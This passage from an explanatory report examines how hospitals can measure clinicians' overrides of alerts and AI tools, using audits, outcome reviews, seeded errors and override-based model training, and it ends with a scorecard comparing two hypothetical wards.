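The physicians dismissed 15 of the 28 correct alerts. Their overall rate of appropriate responses was still 92.4%, mainly because they rightly ignored 340 wrong alerts. Park and colleagues chose alerts that physicians often overrode, so the system as a whole probably performed better than this sample.

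Even counting overrides is difficult. Park and colleagues found an override rate of 92.9%, compared with 61.9% in their earlier study of the same hospital's computer logs. In the logs, an order counted as changed if the physician withdrew it after the alert, but the patients' records showed that many physicians then placed the same order again. The choice of alerts and a change in which company supplied the rules may also explain some of the gap.

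Clinicians sometimes override an alert without disagreeing with it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a study of patients with kidney disease, found that doctors overrode 59.6% of blood pressure alerts, and the most common reason they gave was that they would repeat the measurement. Reasons are also often missing from the records. At two Saudi hospitals, clinicians overrode 95% of 4.4 million drug alerts, and *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports no documented reason for 37.7%.

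### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore warnings, including important ones, after receiving too many irrelevant ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how repeated false alerts can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians overlook the true ones. The review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that people who receive many alerts shift from deliberate thinking to quick rules of thumb. It cites a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance, and overrode more, than those who received fewer than 10. The nurses rated their own vigilance and the study compared them at one point in time, so it can't show that the alerts caused the difference.

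The deterioration alert on the hypothetical ward goes off only about five times a night, but the nurses may also get drug warnings and prompts to complete forms. A hospital therefore has to count everything that interrupts a nurse, not just the alerts from its newest product.

Fatigue is only one explanation for a dismissed alert. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* cautions that an override may reflect a duplicate message, a known exception or a sound clinical decision. An alert can also come at the wrong time. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described opening a chart for a specific purpose and being prompted to update the patient's resuscitation status, which wasn't the priority just then. Sometimes the alert itself is faulty. *A Systematic Approach to Screen,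 Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that told physicians to verify a patient's home medicines before the pharmacists had finished their part of the job, a fault that training physicians to take the alert more seriously would not fix.

### Recent figures for AI tools

Few studies of clinical AI report how often staff override it. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* covers 50 studies, of which four gave override rates, ranging from 12% to 38%. These rates are mostly lower than those for drug alerts, but four studies are too few to show that AI alerts are better. Staff might also accept more AI alerts because they check them less.

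Studies that record whether the AI was right are more useful. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports a video trial of endoscopy for Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer, in which examiners disregarded correct AI guidance in 15.95% of decisions.

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports 499 assessments in which the clinician's initial diagnosis differed from the AI's. Clinicians accepted the AI's diagnosis in 395 and were right in 379 of those. They rejected it in 104 and were right in only 33. Some of the other 71 rejections may not have made the diagnosis worse, because the AI may have been wrong too. Ear specialists with the rank of professor rejected the AI's diagnosis more often than junior doctors did, and 42% of their rejections ended in a correct diagnosis. Encouraging clinicians to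 override the AI more often would probably have made diagnosis of these images less accurate.

For AI-drafted text, the nearest equivalent to an override is an edit. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real-world pilots seldom used the drafted replies and edited nearly all of those they did use. Researchers often count the changes between the draft and the sent message, but a doctor who changes nothing may have found a perfect draft or may not have read it. *For the record* points out that omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the reader has to notice what isn't there. Reviewing is still worthwhile, since a study cited in the same paper found that human review of notes produced by speech recognition cut the rate of clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%.

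### Reviewing a random sample

Measuring how many errors staff miss requires reviewing outputs they accepted. In a pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians rated 356 of 7,545 AI-drafted notes for invented content, omissions and other errors. The pilot also used the vendor's figure for how much of each note physicians had edited. A hospital could do the same for any tool, provided it picks the cases at random, because staff would tend to choose memorable ones.

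Suppose reviewers check all 100 of ward A's rejections and a random 300 of its 900 acceptances. They find 30 warranted overrides and, typically, about 7 missed errors. That implies 21 missed errors across all 900 acceptances, so the ward caught an estimated 30 of 51 errors, or 59%. Allowing for chance in the sampling, the number of missed errors could be anywhere from about 11 to 39, and the share caught between 43% and 73%. The same audit on ward B would typically give an estimate of 20%, with a range of 14% to 29%, so the hospital could be fairly sure that ward A was doing better. At ten minutes a case, the audit would take about 67 hours per ward.

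*Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, gives a rule for deciding when a type of output no longer needs checking. To support a claim that fewer than a fraction *q* of outputs are wrong, reviewers need about 3/*q* consecutive cases without an error. For an error rate below 1%, that means 300 error-free cases. A smaller audit can easily give false comfort, since twenty error-free cases support only a claim that the rate is below about 15%.

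All this assumes that reviewers can tell a wrong output from a right one. In a pilot for *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), ten annotators rated the same 50 clinical AI decisions, which the researchers had already identified as errors. The annotators' agreement on whether each decision contained an error had a kappa of 0.28, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their kappa for whether the decision was unacceptable was 0.04. Kappa tends to be low when nearly all cases belong in one category, which may partly explain these scores. But Park and colleagues' reviewers also scored only 0.28 when judging physicians' responses. Agreement was much higher, at 0.79 to 0.97, in the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, perhaps because a reviewer can check many drug alerts against a published guideline.

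At least two people should therefore judge each case independently, using written criteria, and a third should settle disagreements. None of the three should know whether the ward accepted the output or what happened to the patient. The hospital should publish how often the first two reviewers disagreed, because a catch rate of 60% means little if reviewers can't agree on what counted as an error.

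### Learning from what happened later

Patients' later outcomes can reveal errors that nobody noticed at the time, and breast screening programmes have long used these outcomes to check human readers. In the Dutch data in *Frequency and survival of delayed breast cancer diagnosis*, 1,446 women were diagnosed with cancer between screening rounds after a negative result. Reviewers re-examined the earlier mammograms and judged that screening had missed 345 (24%) of those cancers.

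Hindsight affects such reviews. *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer* notes that up to half of later cancers show something on the earlier images, but the findings range from minor, benign-looking signs to obvious misses. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, cite estimates that 10% to 35% of cancers are missed, with the figure depending partly on whether the reviewer knows the patient later had cancer.

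The hypothetical hospital could review every patient who goes to intensive care within 12 hours of a low score. This takes little effort and finds the errors that matter most. It would miss patients whose low scores were wrong but who recovered anyway.

Outcomes are harder to interpret after an alert. If a nurse follows a true alert and early treatment prevents the patient from deteriorating, a hospital that judges alerts only by whether patients got worse would count that alert as false.

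### Seeded errors in simulation

When a hospital seeds errors into the AI's outputs, it knows in advance which outputs are wrong. Simulation also lets it test how staff respond to rare mistakes without waiting for them to happen.

Tests usually include only a small number of seeded errors. If staff catch 12 of 20, the catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 36% to 81%. That interval rules out a true rate as low as ward B's 20%, but it is too wide to show whether a new training course has helped. To have a good chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 75%, the hospital would need about 150 seeded errors before the course and 150 after it.

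Simulated tests tend to overstate how well staff perform, and an experiment by Evans and colleagues suggests by how much. They inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 normal ones into the everyday work of 14 radiologists over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed in daily work.

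Evans and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how rare cancer is in real screening, where people come to expect a normal result. The laboratory also differed from real screening in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. If rarity also makes staff more likely to miss an AI's errors, a hospital should treat the share of errors its staff catch in simulation as close to the best it can expect on the wards.

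### Seeding errors in live care

That experiment also shows that live seeding is possible. The hospital's ethics board approved it, and all the radiologists had agreed to take part, though nobody told them which cases were inserted. The patients' names were fictitious, and the computer system blocked the cases from official reporting, so no patient could receive treatment because of a test case. A radiologist who tried to enter a final abnormal report learned that the case was a test.

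The radiologists read these scans in batches, hours or days after the women had left, but a nurse acts on a deterioration alert at once. A seeded false alert would send her to a patient who didn't need her while another patient might, and a seeded low score on a real patient could hide an emergency. The hospital should therefore never alter a real patient's output to measure overrides. Even fictitious patients are a poor idea on a ward, because staff would waste time looking for them.

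Live seeding is easier to justify for scans or laboratory slides that nobody needs urgently. Staff should agree to it beforehand, there should be too few inserted cases to delay real ones, and the system must remove each inserted case before anyone acts on it. Staff may still begin to suspect that odd results are tests, and the programme has done harm if a radiologist dismisses even one real finding for that reason.

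Airports routinely use live seeding. Threat image projection software adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Security officers learn whether they spotted it, and they see more threats than they otherwise would. European rules set a minimum hit rate at many airports (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). An officer who falls below it must complete more training and pass a test before returning to the job.

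The officers at one European airport caught 88% of the projected threats. But when 51 of them rated 600 of the images, they found about a third unrealistic, for example because a gun lay on top of a small purse where no attacker would leave it. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the hit rate probably overstates how well officers would detect real threats, though it is useful for comparing officers. A hospital would face the same problem if its seeded errors were too crude. A seeded error could also do more harm in a hospital than a false threat does at an airport, where it usually causes a short delay.

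### Using overrides to improve the model

Overrides might also help correct the software. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating each override as training data. Developers of language models already use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people choose the better of two outputs and training pushes the model towards their choices. A clinician who rejects a recommendation and does something else makes a similar choice, and the hospital can later see how the patient fared.

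The company Altitude developed the framework from its own work with patients who have chronic diseases. The framework's predictions are still being tested. Its most practical part is a list of five kinds of override, shown here with examples from the hypothetical ward.

| Kind of override | Example | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The nurse sees a loose probe that the software can't detect | The data the software receives |
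| Judgement | An experienced nurse has the same information and disagrees | The model |
| Workflow | The nurse agrees but has no time to act until later | Staffing or timing, and leave the case out of the training data |
| Protocol | A ward rule requires a different response | The software's record of local rules |
| Capability | A new nurse agrees but doesn't feel able to take the next step | Training and support for the nurse |

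Only judgement overrides are direct evidence that the model is wrong. Staff don't usually label their overrides, so the software has to infer the kind of override from what they did instead, their past decisions and what their colleagues do.

Singh and colleagues then give more weight to capable clinicians. Leaving out the patient's condition and the payment contract, on which the values also depend, their formula is:

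P(clinician prefers her own action to the AI's) = σ(β × [value of her action − value of the AI's])

Here σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1, and β = β₀ + β₁κ, where κ is the clinician's estimated capability from 0 to 1. If her action is better by one unit, a β of 0.5 gives a 62% chance that she prefers it, and a β of 2 gives 88%. Under this formula, a more capable clinician's choices are therefore stronger evidence of which action is better.

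The weighting is meant to prevent what Singh and colleagues call suppression bias. Suppose an AI correctly recommends that primary care clinicians start a heart failure drug. Of 50 clinicians, 35 refuse because they have never prescribed it and lack confidence, while 15 experienced ones accept. A model that counted every decision equally would learn to stop recommending the drug.

The weighting solves this only if it is strong enough. A simplified version of the method treats each decision as a weighted vote, with a capability of 0.2 for the 35 clinicians and 0.9 for the 15 experienced ones. With β₀ at 0.1 and β₁ at 0.9, the experienced clinicians win by 13.7 to 9.8. With both at 0.5, they lose by 14.3 to 21, and the good recommendation still disappears.

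Uniform acceptance also gives the model misleading feedback. One of the paper's hypothetical clinicians accepts 95% of recommendations without much thought. Until patients' outcomes are known, the model learns from her acceptances as if she had judged each recommendation to be correct.

The weighting also amplifies bad habits that capable clinicians share. If an organisation has taught its best doctors to refer too few patients to cardiologists, the model will learn to recommend fewer referrals. Once it stops recommending them, clinicians can't accept or reject them, so the model gets no feedback to correct the mistake. The override rate would fall, which a manager might mistake for success. Singh and colleagues suggest occasionally showing recommendations the model now rates poorly, comparing the model's recommendations with clinical guidelines, and tracking what it no longer recommends.

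The measure of capability is partly circular because it rates clinicians as more capable when the model predicts their decisions well. A nurse who correctly rejects a faulty model's recommendations could therefore get a low rating, and her overrides would count for less. Singh and colleagues check the finished model against patients' outcomes to guard against this, but they acknowledge that it is hard to establish which decision caused which outcome.

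They also argue that their method suits chronic care better than emergencies, because in chronic care the same decisions recur and results appear over months. A deterioration alert is therefore a poor candidate for it. If trained on dismissals like those in the Seoul emergency department, the alert might learn to withhold more than half of its correct warnings.

### Learning from staff without judging them

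The system that Singh and colleagues describe would also give supervisors a dashboard of individual clinicians' capability gaps, so that they can direct support to people who need it. But if a nurse knows that her supervisor can see a capability score based partly on her overrides, she has a reason to accept more outputs. Doing so makes her look more capable, and the developer learns less from her acceptances about whether the outputs were right.

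Override data are also a weak basis for judging one person. If a nurse responds to 100 outputs, five of which are wrong, and catches three of the errors, her catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 15% to 95%. Her manager would learn almost nothing about how well she catches errors, even with a perfect review of every case. Judging individuals is somewhat easier to defend at an airport, where software inserts threats often and records where they are.

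A hospital can share records of staff decisions for model training without using them to assess individuals. The developer may need to know that the same person made 40 decisions, but not who that person is, so the hospital can replace names with codes and keep the key from both the vendor and line managers. It can assess individuals with the simulated competency test instead. The hospital should put this arrangement in writing before data collection starts, even where the law sets no limit on sharing such data.

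The clinical safety lead still needs a way to identify anyone who, according to the audit, repeatedly dismisses alerts without seeing the patient. Acting on specific cases that reviewers have examined is fairer than acting on an override rate.

### A scorecard

A catch rate shows how many errors get past staff, but not why. The scorecard below measures each step of an override separately.

| Step | How to measure it | Remedy if it is the weak step |
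|---|---|---|
| Chance to check | Time from output to response on real shifts, and how often staff opened the underlying readings | Fewer alerts, protected time or more staff |
| Recognition | In simulation, a private note of whether the output looks wrong, made before acting | Clinical teaching, practice with seeded errors or a clearer display |
| Willingness to act | How often staff follow an output they privately noted as wrong, including when a colleague playing a senior doctor insists | Clear authority, fair reviews, protection from reprisal and coaching for seniors |
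| Effect | Whether each rejection reached the pager, the score and the doctor's list | Repair of the software, or a change of supplier |

The private note is the most useful item because it can show whether a nurse missed an error or noticed it and kept quiet, which an observer can't tell. The hospital should record unnecessary overrides alongside these figures.

Suppose the hospital used the scorecard to trace the 50 wrong outputs on each ward, with invented results:

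| What happened to the 50 wrong outputs | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody had a chance to check | 5 | 5 |
| Staff checked but didn't notice the error | 10 | 10 |
| Staff noticed but followed the output | 4 | 24 |
| Staff tried to reject it, but the control failed | 1 | 1 |
| Staff rejected it successfully | 30 | 10 |

Staff on the two wards are equally good at recognising errors, but of the 35 errors noticed on each ward, ward B's staff act on only 11, compared with 31 on ward A. A course that helped ward B's staff notice five more errors would raise the number they catch from 10 to about 11. If they became as willing to act as ward A's staff, they would catch about 28. The hospital should therefore start by finding out what happens on ward B when somebody disagrees with the software.
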